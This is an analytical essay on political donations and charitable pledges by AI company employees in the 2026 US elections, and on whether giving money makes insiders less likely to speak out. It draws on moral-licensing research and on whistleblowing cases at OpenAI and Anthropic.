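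Advertising prices favour campaigns too. In the weeks before an election, federal law entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to a broadcaster's lowest rate. If a station charges a super PAC double that rate, a $3,500 donation to a campaign buys as much airtime as a $7,000 donation to the super PAC.

Super PAC ads may also have little to do with what their donors care about. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad recommended Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA". Another praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Ads like these can help elect someone who agrees with the donors about AI, but they won't persuade many voters that AI matters.

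Nobody has measured how much more a dollar of hard money achieved in these races, and Steinhauser's view is a professional's judgement. It is most plausible early in a campaign, when a few thousand dollars can determine whether the candidate hires another organiser, and less plausible for a campaign that already has all the staff it can use.

### What the cap does to a fortune

The cap on hard-money donations is the same for a billionaire as for a well-paid engineer. A rich donor can support more candidates, but only a limited number of close races include a candidate who cares about AI. Great wealth therefore adds little to what an insider can do with hard money. It helps much more with super PACs, which have no such cap.

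Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, gave Bores's campaign the maximum of $7,000. He also gave $50,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, and was at first its only donor. By October he had given Dream NYC $790,000, about 113 times the maximum he could give the campaign. Together, 45 Anthropic employees had given the campaign $254,000 by the end of June, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

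The listing makes much larger gifts possible in 2028. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races in the whole 2026 cycle. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders should have about $176 million after tax from the shares they sold in the offering, enough to cover that spending twice.

### The Brockmans and Leading the Future

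So far, the largest political gifts from an insider have gone to the other side of the debate over AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. That is almost five times what the tracker shows for all of Anthropic's employees. The Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump.

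Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its other main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI. It supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. The network follows the model that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, used in 2024. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes this model as raising a large sum, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and rewarding friends in both parties.

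Its defenders say they want good regulation too. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the Washington Examiner that its agenda centres on "establishing a responsible national framework on AI" (*Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026). Its defenders also argue that AI regulation could impose burdensome compliance costs on technology companies, according to Political Bytes (2026). Brockman's stated reason is broader. He told WIRED, in an interview quoted by Gizmodo, that AI will be the most impactful technology humanity has ever created and that what matters most is "making that benefit everyone".

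NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Congress twice declined to limit those laws in 2025. The case for one national standard is reasonable, since a small developer would struggle to follow fifty different statutes. But a national standard could be stricter than the RAISE Act or require almost nothing, and the network spent millions trying to defeat a man who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws.

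Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in total, but the second half, due in early 2026, never arrived. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Ten days before Brockman's message, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that his support for Leading the Future was personal and that no outside political group speaks for the company.

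*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with the reversal. So does Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that some of them fund, though it has an interest in saying so. The payment was already late by the time of the message, so Brockman may have had other reasons. If the staff's complaints did make the difference, they kept $25 million away from Leading the Future, far more than OpenAI's employees have given to its opponents. That would be a strong reason for an insider to complain rather than donate, at least when the person funding the other side works at the same company.

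### The company's money and the staff's

Anthropic has also given $40 million of its own money to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) founded in November 2025 to promote AI safeguards. Its founders are two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. Three super PACs work alongside it: Public First is bipartisan, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats.

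Anthropic made two gifts of $20 million, in February and July 2026. Neither may be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026). The company was vague about this when it announced the first gift, and many news organisations assumed the money would pay for election advertising. It disclosed the restriction only when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The misunderstanding probably helped Public First by making it look like a better-funded opponent than it was. At the end of June, its three super PACs had only about $1.8 million in cash, compared with $31 million for Leading the Future.

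The gifts can still affect elections indirectly despite the restriction. Public First Action can use Anthropic's money for public education and save other donors' money for campaigns. Spending on education also raises the amount the group can spend on elections, because a 501(c)(4) may not make election work its primary activity, and lawyers usually take that to mean less than half of its spending. Under that reading, if the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend nearly $40 million of other donors' money on elections. Education can also look a lot like campaigning. One of the group's advertisements told voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards.

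AnthroPAC, which Anthropic announced in April, carries the company's name, but its money comes from employees, who may each give up to $5,000 a year. Transformer expected it to support candidates from both parties. An employee who gives to AnthroPAC lets the committee choose the candidates, so her gift reveals much less about her own views than a donation to Bores would.

Amodei's personal donations aren't restricted the way the company's are. In May he gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can use the money to support or oppose candidates. Five Anthropic employees gave the PAC more than $2 million.

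### Bores lost and Wiener won

Bores finished second in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. Micah Lasher, a fellow state assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote. Super PACs that favour AI safeguards had spent about $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future had spent about $8 million opposing him, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

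The $19 million spent in support of Bores was nearly matched by about $18 million against him, which came from Leading the Future and from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York who put $10 million behind Lasher. Lasher was also the favourite, so the result doesn't show that the $19 million achieved nothing. Bores might have done much worse without the money, or about the same. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* recounts that during the campaign each side showed reporters a poll suggesting that its own ads were working, and that the polls contradicted each other.

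Leading the Future didn't get what it wanted either. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. Donors who wanted a vote for AI regulation may still have got one, though the candidate they backed, who had already written a law regulating AI, lost. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

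The race might have mattered more for its effect on other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these super PACs are partly sending a signal. Leading the Future wants legislators to expect attacks if they push for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First wants them to expect support. A legislator watching New York could have learned either lesson. The number and strictness of AI bills introduced in 2027 could indicate which, but public anger about AI could also explain the result.

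Wiener won San Francisco's congressional race in November and will succeed Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. He beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). Chan conceded the day after the vote (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*).

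Neither Wiener's victory nor Bores's defeat shows whether insiders' gifts work. Wiener was already a prominent state senator, and people like to give to candidates who look likely to win. A list of winners can be misleading, as the cryptocurrency industry's record shows. Fairshake's spokesman boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

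Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, so voters had few chances to show whether it worked. The largest amount spent on such a race was $4.8 million, which Leading the Future's affiliates used to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

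The South Carolina result suggests that industry money can become a liability, but Republicans also did badly elsewhere that night. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. Because there were so few contests and national politics affected all of them, an insider can't tell from the 2026 results whether her donation of $7,000 or $500,000 made any difference.

### A gift with the donor's name on it

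The filings are public, so colleagues and reporters can look them up and learn something about the donors. How much dissent a gift expresses depends on where the donor works.

An OpenAI engineer who gives to Bores is publicly opposing a cause that her company's president has funded with $25 million. Mission Local found that sixteen OpenAI employees had given Bores's campaign $86,000 by the end of June, and seventeen had given Wiener $93,000. An Anthropic engineer who makes the same gift is on the same side as her chief executive. She may want stricter rules for her own employer, but the filing wouldn't show that she disagrees with it about anything. Counting her as a dissenter would make the two companies look much more alike than they are.

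Some donors publicly explain their reasons for giving, which the filing leaves out. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, gave $200,000 to Dream NYC and is among the employees who support Guardrails Alliance. He told WIRED, in a story reposted by Fast Feed, that he had spent four years working on ways to reduce AI's harms to society. He feared that this research would go to waste unless it led to "guardrails that hold private companies accountable". His donation gave a reporter a reason to ask, and he responded by criticising his industry under his own name.

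Most other employees may feel less free to do that. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that these donors have talents that are hard to replace and presumably have job security. OpenAI says its employees may donate as private individuals, but a recruiter or junior engineer who reads the filings could reasonably decide that she faces more risk than a senior researcher does.

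Disclosure can also come too late to tell voters what a donor wants from an election. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his $1 million in May, in a year when Public First had spent mainly on Bores. Bores lost in June, and the filing that revealed the gift appeared three weeks later, on 15 July.

Voters who do hear about such gifts may not like them. Bores's opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires because Public First supported him. Lasher told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would take his cues from neither. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that needn't name their donors. It puts Anthropic in the same small class of mega-donors as Andreessen and Brockman, and argues that all of them have a direct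 interest in how the government regulates AI.

The best defense of Bores and Wiener is that they backed AI regulation before the donations. Wiener introduced SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI bill, in 2024, and Bores had written the RAISE Act before super PACs spent any money on him, so the money can't have bought those positions. They also had no say over what the super PACs did, since the law forbids coordination. And many of the donors were asking for rules that would bind their own employers.

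That answers the charge about the past better than the charge about the future. Rules that Anthropic can easily meet might benefit it if its competitors find them harder to meet. A bill that Anthropic opposed, such as one to halt the training of its next model, would be a better test of a candidate's independence, and a member of Congress who hoped for another $15 million in 2028 would have a reason to hesitate before voting for it. Capped gifts create much less of that pressure, because no single donor's $7,000 is worth changing a vote for. Forty-five colleagues can still form a bloc, but a candidate could replace their combined $254,000 more easily than the support of a friendly super PAC. According to The Information, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, has been steering small amounts of technology money to fellow Democrats because he thinks voters will mind it less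 than billionaire-sized gifts.

So the publicity that makes a donation a statement also gives opponents something to use against the candidate. An insider who worries about that can give to Public First Action instead, but then voters and colleagues would probably never learn that someone inside the company wanted stricter rules.

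## Does giving money make an insider less likely to speak out?

No study has measured whether donating makes AI company employees less likely to speak out. It would be hard to compare their behavior before and after they donate, because donor-advised funds (DAFs) keep most of the giving private, and a lot of criticism happens in meetings and on internal chat, where outsiders can't count it. The only evidence is indirect: donors' financial interests, experiments on whether one good deed leads to another, and what a few employees have written about their own motives.

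### A pledge as a stake in the share price

Suppose an Anthropic employee holds $10 million of vested stock and gives a quarter of it to a donor-advised fund (DAF), and Anthropic matches the gift one-to-one. She keeps $7.5 million and the DAF holds $5 million. If the share price then falls by 20%, she loses $1.5 million and the DAF loses $1 million. If she had given nothing, she would have lost $2 million and charity would have lost nothing. With the three-to-one match that early employees could get, the DAF would hold $10 million and lose $2 million.

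| After a 20% fall | Her own loss | Charity's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| 1:1 match, DAF keeps the shares | $1.5 million | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| 3:1 match, DAF keeps the shares | $1.5 million | $2 million | $3.5 million |
| Either match, DAF has sold the shares | $1.5 million | $0 | $1.5 million |

In general, if she gives a fraction *g* of her stock and gets a match of *m* to one, the total value that depends on the share price, counting both her shares and the DAF's, is (1 + *gm*) times what she started with until the DAF sells. With no match, the total stays the same and part of the risk moves from her to charity. A match increases the total because Anthropic adds its own shares. Once the DAF sells, only the shares she kept still depend on the price, so the total is smaller than before she gave.

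Whether the gift makes her more or less eager to protect the stock price depends on how much she minds a loss to charity. With the one-to-one match, the gift takes $500,000 off her own loss and adds $1 million to charity's, so she has more reason to protect the price if she minds a charity losing a dollar more than half as much as losing one herself. With the three-to-one match, that threshold falls from half to a quarter. Someone who gives away a quarter of her stock may well care that much.

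An employee who has given stock to a donor-advised fund (DAF) can protect charity from a fall in its price by asking the fund to sell, but the lock-up prevents most of Anthropic's staff from doing that until spring 2027. Early employees who pledged half their stock, the most that the old match covered, are the most exposed. If one of them has $10 million in stock, she will keep $5 million and charity will get $20 million, including the match. A 20% fall before the DAF can sell would cost her and charity $5 million in total, compared with $2 million if she had pledged nothing.

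One Anthropic employee who has made a legally binding pledge of half their equity thinks the pledge adds very little to their reasons for wanting the company to succeed. Their colleagues have pledged far more in total and will probably support similar causes, so the employee estimates that someone who cares about those causes would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially without making a pledge of their own. Anthropic's employees could eventually direct about $66 billion, including the match. A 20% fall in the company's value would reduce that by $13 billion, which is far more than the $1 million at risk in one person's donor-advised fund.

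But if this argument is right, the conflict of interest is no smaller, and more people have it. An employee who has made no pledge herself but hopes her colleagues will fund AI safety would have nearly the same reason to protect the share price as they do. So would people at the charities that expect the money.

### What speaking out would cost

These calculations matter only if criticism lowers the share price, and one critic rarely does that. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns about AI safety. His post announcing this warned that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post soon had over 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic listed above its last private price. The price might have been even higher without his post, but hardly any insider can expect a bigger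 audience.

Suppose the employee with $10 million thinks there is a 2% chance that her disclosure would take 10% off the stock price, an expected fall of 0.2%. If she has given nothing, her expected loss is $20,000. If she has given a quarter of her stock, the expected loss to her and charity together is $25,000 with the one-to-one match and $35,000 with the three-to-one match. The extra $5,000 or $15,000 is unlikely to stop someone who still has $7.5 million from speaking out.

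Her job is worth far more. Say she has another $4 million of unvested stock and plans to give away a quarter of it with a one-to-one match. If speaking out ends her employment, she loses $3 million and charities lose $2 million. With the three-to-one match, charities lose $4 million. She would forfeit the $4 million of stock even if she weren't a donor, but the matching shares add to the total loss, and some of it falls on people she wanted to help.

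Coxon gave up his unvested stock when he left Anthropic after four months. By his account, employees must stay six months before any of their stock vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he might gain if customers switched from Anthropic to OpenAI. That seems unlikely to be his motive, because his warning was about the whole industry.

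Giving also makes silence easier to justify. An employee who stays quiet to protect her own fortune may suspect she is being selfish, but if she does it to keep earning money for malaria nets or safety research, she can think of her silence as a sacrifice. Sometimes she will be right. If her complaint is minor, or several colleagues have already made it, $2 million for good charities could easily achieve more than her resignation letter. But she has to make that comparison herself, and staying quiet, which raises more for charity, also leaves her richer and still employed.

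The employer's control over donation rounds and matching could also discourage insiders from speaking out. An insider hoping for another round or a better match has a small reason not to annoy the people who decide. Once the shares trade freely, the employer has this kind of influence only through the match.

Stock can also make it easier to speak out, because someone with several million dollars can live without a salary if they are fired. Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character, discussed this trade-off with readers of his post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He planned to accept the equity and the conflict of interest that came with it, but to keep the option of giving the equity up if his role or the situation changed. Besides what he might donate, he valued security, freedom to choose later jobs, and being able to pay for his own projects.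 Someone who gave away a quarter of a large holding would keep most of that freedom, but someone who gave away nearly everything would depend on a salary again and might find it harder to risk their job.

One reader suggested that companies pay safety staff in cash instead of stock, but Carlsmith was unsure. If total pay stayed the same, this would remove one source of bias, though employees may still fear losing their salaries. If total pay fell, it could push good researchers who also care about money into jobs that make the models more powerful.

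The employee who pledged half their equity thinks money is a minor influence. They have argued inside Anthropic for things that would be commercially costly, and aren't sure they ever thought about their equity while doing so. Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that affects their decisions. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt their claim, but thought other pressures were much stronger, such as having a stable, high-status job, not wanting to hurt colleagues' feelings and enjoying being in the know.

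If that is right, donating makes little difference to whether an employee speaks out, because people who never give face the same pressures. This is only one person's account of their own thinking, and that person has a stake in the answer. But the expected price effects above are small enough to make the account believable, at least for ordinary employees. It is less believable for founders, who have far more stock and whose criticism investors would take much more seriously.

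Owning stock may even help a critic inside the company. A participant in the same discussion suggested that an employee could be more persuasive if she told her colleagues that caution would cost her money too. Outsiders, who find it hard to tell what is good for the company, would probably still prefer to hear from someone with no stake.

### Does a good deed license silence?

Giving could also make an insider quieter for a reason unrelated to the share price. Moral licensing is the proposed tendency of people to behave less well after a good deed because they feel they have earned the right to. An engineer who has given $2.5 million to safety research might feel that she has done her part and then let a worrying test result pass without comment, which would be crowding out rather than substitution.

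Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the original demonstration of moral licensing in 2001. Participants who had picked a Black applicant for one job were later more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Similarly, people who had first shown that they weren't sexist were more willing to describe a stereotypically male job as better suited to a man. Other researchers then reported licensing in cheating, charitable giving and environmental behaviour.

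*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants. It found that people who had done or recalled something good then behaved worse than a control group, by about a third of a standard deviation on average (*d* = 0.31). If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the good-deed group would behave worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of that size would be too weak to predict what any one employee will do, but it could matter across thousands of them.

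The estimate is probably too high. The published studies in that analysis had larger effects than the unpublished ones, which suggests that journals or researchers were leaving out disappointing results. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed a larger collection of studies after correcting errors in it. The collection had listed one experiment's effect at about six times its true size because the original report labelled a standard error as a standard deviation.

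Kuper and Bott then used two methods to estimate the effect without publication bias. The first assumes that small, imprecise studies are usually published only if they find a large effect. They plotted each study's effect against its imprecision and estimated what a perfectly precise study would find. The result was −0.05, or no licensing at all. For the second, they estimated how likely a study with a non-significant result is to be published and adjusted for the missing studies, which gave 0.18. They thought the first estimate could be too low and the second too high.

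New experiments have also mostly found little or no effect. The Many Labs 3 project repeated the Monin and Miller experiment with 3,134 people and found an effect of 0.15, about half the 2015 estimate. A later replication, *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), found no consistent effect. Blanken's own group had tried to reproduce a different result, in which people who wrote about their positive traits then gave less to charity. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports that all three attempts failed, including one with 940 participants.

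Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) ran the widest test so far, in *Moral Licensing*. They drew experiments at random from the published literature rather than choosing famous ones, and 22 doctoral students each reran one online with 2.5 times as many participants as the original. This gave 25 findings to compare.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing (a good deed led to worse behaviour) | 73% | 8% |
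| Consistency (a good deed led to better behaviour) | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

Three of the five replications that found consistency were about charitable giving, the topic closest to insiders' donations. The low rate of licensing is unsurprising because the original experiments were small. If the true effects were as small as the replications found, the median original study had only an 11% chance of detecting its effect.

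### Who is watching

The best remaining case for moral licensing comes from *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was about zero in experiments where nobody could see what participants did and 0.51 in those where somebody clearly could. This pattern would make sense if people care more about their reputation than about a private moral balance. Someone who has already shown others that she is good can behave a little less well in front of them without losing their good opinion. The pattern would also explain why the online replications by Donnelly and colleagues found so little.

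The figure of 0.51 is the most encouraging result for the theory, but also one of the least certain. It comes from just 11 effects and 546 people, and the range of plausible values runs from zero to 0.79. The analysis also compares different experiments, so something other than the audience could explain the larger effects in the experiments that had one.

If reputation drives licensing, anonymous grants from a DAF should have little effect on whether the donor speaks out. The risk would be greater for gifts that colleagues can see, such as a campaign donation listed in federal filings or a founder's public pledge. A pledge might make the founder less likely to speak out even before any money is given. In the same meta-analysis, participants who had only stated an intention to do something good showed a fairly large licensing effect of 0.53, though that figure comes from only five results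 and is not corrected for publication bias.

A visible gift can also change how other people judge the donor. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* reviews research in which people condemned a hit-and-run driver or an unfaithful spouse less if they knew that the person had previously helped the homeless. Subordinates have also been more tolerant of an abusive boss who had behaved well before. There is much less research on this than on people excusing themselves, but it may matter more for insiders because much of the pressure to speak out comes from other people. Friends who would otherwise ask an engineer why she had kept quiet about a dangerous model may not do so if they know she gave away half her stock. Staff who admire the founders' 80% pledge may give them the benefit of the doubt on a safety decision.

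An employer's generosity could affect its workers too. John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested this in a field experiment, reported in the working paper *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017). They hired more than 3,000 people for a real short-term job and told some of them that the employer was giving to charity. The share of workers who shirked was about 20% higher in that group than in the group that heard nothing about charity, which is like a rise from 30% to 36%. List and Momeni think the workers felt licensed by the good their employer was doing. Donnelly and colleagues reproduced few licensing results, but one was similar. In that study, people reported less of their taxable income after earning it through a platform with a social purpose.

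Anthropic's mission and donation match might have the same effect on its staff, but it is hard to say which behaviour they would license. In the field experiment, workers cheated the employer that was giving to charity, and speaking out is also disloyal from the employer's point of view. Licensing would make an employee quieter after giving if she thinks staying silent is wrong, but more willing to speak out if she thinks doing so would betray her colleagues. None of the experiments tested a choice where people disagree this much about which option is moral.

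### When one act leads to another

The opposite theory is that a first good act makes people more likely to do another. Someone who donates to a cause starts to see herself as a supporter and acts like one. On this view, an engineer who funds a watchdog would find it harder to keep quiet when the watchdog criticises a model she worked on, because she already sees herself as one of the watchdog's supporters.

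Donnelly and colleagues list several conditions that psychologists have proposed to explain when each effect occurs, but warn that nobody understands the question well. A good deed that requires no sacrifice may license bad behaviour, while one that does require sacrifice leads to more good behaviour. A recent good deed may also license bad behaviour, while one further in the past may encourage more good behaviour. People who see a good deed as progress towards a goal may relax afterwards, while people who see it as a sign of what they care about keep going.

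Most of these conditions suggest that insiders' gifts will lead to consistency. An employee who gives away a quarter of her wealth gives up a lot, even after tax relief. Years may pass after her pledge before she has something to disclose, whereas most of the experiments covered a single session. How she thinks about the gift is harder to predict. Matching programmes encourage donors to think in totals, and an employee who tracks how many millions she has directed to charity is thinking about progress. A founder who will never spend most of his money could feel that even a billion-dollar gift cost him almost nothing.

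*The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), by Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza, examines how publicity changes the effect of token support, meaning easy gestures such as wearing a ribbon, signing a petition or joining a group online. In one experiment, people received a poppy in support of veterans, either to wear openly or in an envelope, before someone asked them for a donation. Those who had shown their support privately gave more than those who had shown it publicly. The researchers argue that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one makes people think about their own values and want to live up to them.

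This agrees with the finding that licensing mostly happens in front of an audience. It implies that the gifts that reveal most about an insider's views, such as a donation to Alex Bores's campaign, would be the most likely to leave her feeling that she had said enough. A DAF grant that nobody knows about would be more likely to lead to something further. But a poppy costs nothing, while a campaign donor gives thousands of dollars and puts her employer's name in a public database. The experiment is therefore more relevant to an employee who signs an open letter alongside hundreds of colleagues than to one who gives $200,000.

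Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI engineer who gave that much to a super PAC, later criticised the industry in the press. Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic followed his campaign donation with much larger gifts to a super PAC. Both behaved consistently, but only Cerón Uribe's later act was speech. Even if the consistency theory is right, it doesn't predict that an insider's next act will be a riskier kind than the last, because an insider can stay consistent by giving more money without ever speaking publicly.

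### Money, time and risk

Economists have studied a similar question: whether donating money replaces volunteering. People who give money are also more likely to give time, but that could be because generous people do both. Tax changes are a better test. If a larger tax deduction makes giving cheaper and people then volunteer less, they are treating the two as substitutes. Using a survey of people in Florida, Eleanor Brown and Hamilton Lankford concluded in 1992 that the two were complements, because people also volunteered more when giving money was cheaper.

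A lawyer who earns $300 an hour could do more for a food bank by working an extra hour and donating her pay than by packing boxes. *Why Do People Volunteer?* (2019), by Alexander Brown, Jonathan Meer and J. Forrest Williams, reports laboratory experiments in which participants worked at a task to earn money either for themselves or for a charity they chose, sometimes at different rates. They could also give the charity any of their own earnings at the end. Suppose a task pays 10 cents if someone works for herself and 8 cents if she works for the charity. After 100 tasks, she could give the charity $10 by donating her own earnings, but only $8 by working for it directly. Participants strongly preferred to work directly for the charity, even when this cost them or the charity money.

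People therefore seem to get something from acting personally that they don't get from paying, so a donation may not satisfy an insider's wish to do something about a danger she has seen herself. If she wanted to warn the public, she may not feel she has done so by donating to a group that might.

However, volunteering is only partly comparable to speaking out. Volunteers usually choose something pleasant or sociable that their friends and employers approve of, and they can try it for a few hours and stop. An engineer who publicly accuses her company of hiding a safety problem can't take it back, and may lose her job, her unvested stock and many of her friends in one day. She may also face a legal dispute that she can't fund from her DAF. Charities often ask their donors to volunteer and their volunteers to donate, which helps giving and volunteering increase together. Watchdogs that accept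 insiders' money have less reason to ask those donors to go public, since a donor who loses her job has less to give next year.

So even if giving time and giving money are complements, speaking out and giving money may not be. When a worthwhile act is also frightening, a safe alternative becomes more attractive. The volunteering studies don't capture this effect, because none of the participants was afraid of volunteering.

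### A promise not to count the money

One Anthropic employee, who joined in 2021, wrote down a set of personal commitments before starting the job and added to them as new issues came up. One commitment was not to count "my pay or pledged donations" as a reason against leaving or speaking out. The employee mentioned this in the same online discussion in which Jaan Tallinn defended his investment in Anthropic.

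The employee didn't want to publish the whole list but said they would quit if, for example, they decided that Anthropic was on balance bad for the world, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust was abolished without a good replacement, if the company severely or wilfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy or misled the public about it, or if they lost trust in the leadership's integrity.

The promise shows that at least one insider took seriously the risk that pledged donations could become a reason for silence, and committed to preventing it. It also helps that the insider set the original conditions for resigning in 2021, when Anthropic's stock was worth very little and they had much less to lose than they do now. An employee who had never written down such conditions could slowly raise her standard for resigning as her shares grew more valuable, without noticing.

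But money can affect a decision even when the person deciding doesn't consider it. An employee may sincerely refuse to weigh her pledge against a safety violation, and still be slower to decide that a violation occurred. Words like "severe" and "wilful" leave a lot of room for this. In the discussion, a critic asked why version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy didn't count, since the company had rewritten its own commitments. The critic anticipated the answer that Anthropic had followed its stated process for changing the policy, and argued that a promise to resign over violations achieves little if the company can change the policy whenever it becomes too burdensome.

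The employee had already written that they strongly disagreed with the critics, partly because of non-public information, and would have "quit and spoken out years ago otherwise". That may be right, but an employee whose judgement had shifted with the share price would sincerely say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell which kind of employee this is. Outsiders haven't seen the full list, so they can't check it against what Anthropic has done, and the employee faces no consequences for failing to act on it.

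Employees could strengthen such a commitment by modeling it on Tallinn's yearly funding pledge, which had a formula and a deadline. An engineer could promise that if the company releases a model without a risk report that its policy requires, she will say so publicly within 30 days, rather than promising to act on a severe violation. She could give the full list of such promises to a friend who owns no AI stock and agree to let the friend decide whether the company has crossed a line. She would still have to speak out herself, and by then that might mean giving up several million dollars, some of it promised to charity.

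## What can testimony do that a donation cannot, and who has done both?

A donation can fund years of work by a watchdog's researchers and lawyers, and an insider can give it privately. But outsiders learn what happens inside an AI company only when an insider talks to a reporter or legislator, or posts on social media. People may also take a warning more seriously from someone who helped build the technology and gave something up to talk about it.

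### A secret no outsider knew to look for

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, as did those who signed and broke the agreement. Signers couldn't even reveal that the agreement existed, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. (AIWI, formerly OAISIS, is a nonprofit that supports AI company employees who want to raise concerns.)

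Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, after two years on its governance and safety teams, and refused to sign its exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote in an online comment that this had cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, which implies that the family had $300,000 to $350,000 left.

Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it had never done so, and promised to drop the clause and release most of the people who had signed it. By one estimate there were more than 500 of them. Anthropic, which had used similar terms in its severance agreements, removed them too.

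Kokotajlo kept his stock, though he had no reason to expect that when he refused to sign the agreement. Within a week of his comment, OpenAI had given up a practice that dated back to 2017. A watchdog with $10 million could have hired excellent lawyers to fight the agreements, but without his comment it would not have known about them.

In the online discussion that followed, someone asked whether Kokotajlo would have done more good by signing, keeping the equity and donating it. The $2 million would pay for one person for about 14 years at PauseAI US or about four years at AVERI, based on the budgets per head of these two groups, both founded by critics of AI companies. Someone replied that his freedom to criticise was worth more, because he might later lead work on AI policy, and people who have promised not to criticise an AI developer shouldn't hold such jobs. Kokotajlo now runs the AI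 Futures Project, a donor-funded nonprofit that forecasts AI progress.

Kokotajlo's case makes testimony look somewhat more effective than it usually is. A secret agreement is easy to prove, embarrassing to defend and easy to abandon, and few insiders will have anything like that to reveal. He also remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. AIWI thinks his disclosure influenced whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 and a proposed federal law, but it also calls the direct link to policy unknown. The link to OpenAI's change of terms is much clearer.

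### A warning that revealed very little

Jacob Coxon reached a larger audience when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, but he disclosed less inside information. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that it would. His main message was that people who build AI think it could kill everyone.

Anyone interested could already have known that. In 2022 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine learning researchers, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question asked specifically about humans losing control, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Few people outside the field noticed the survey, but Coxon's post went viral.

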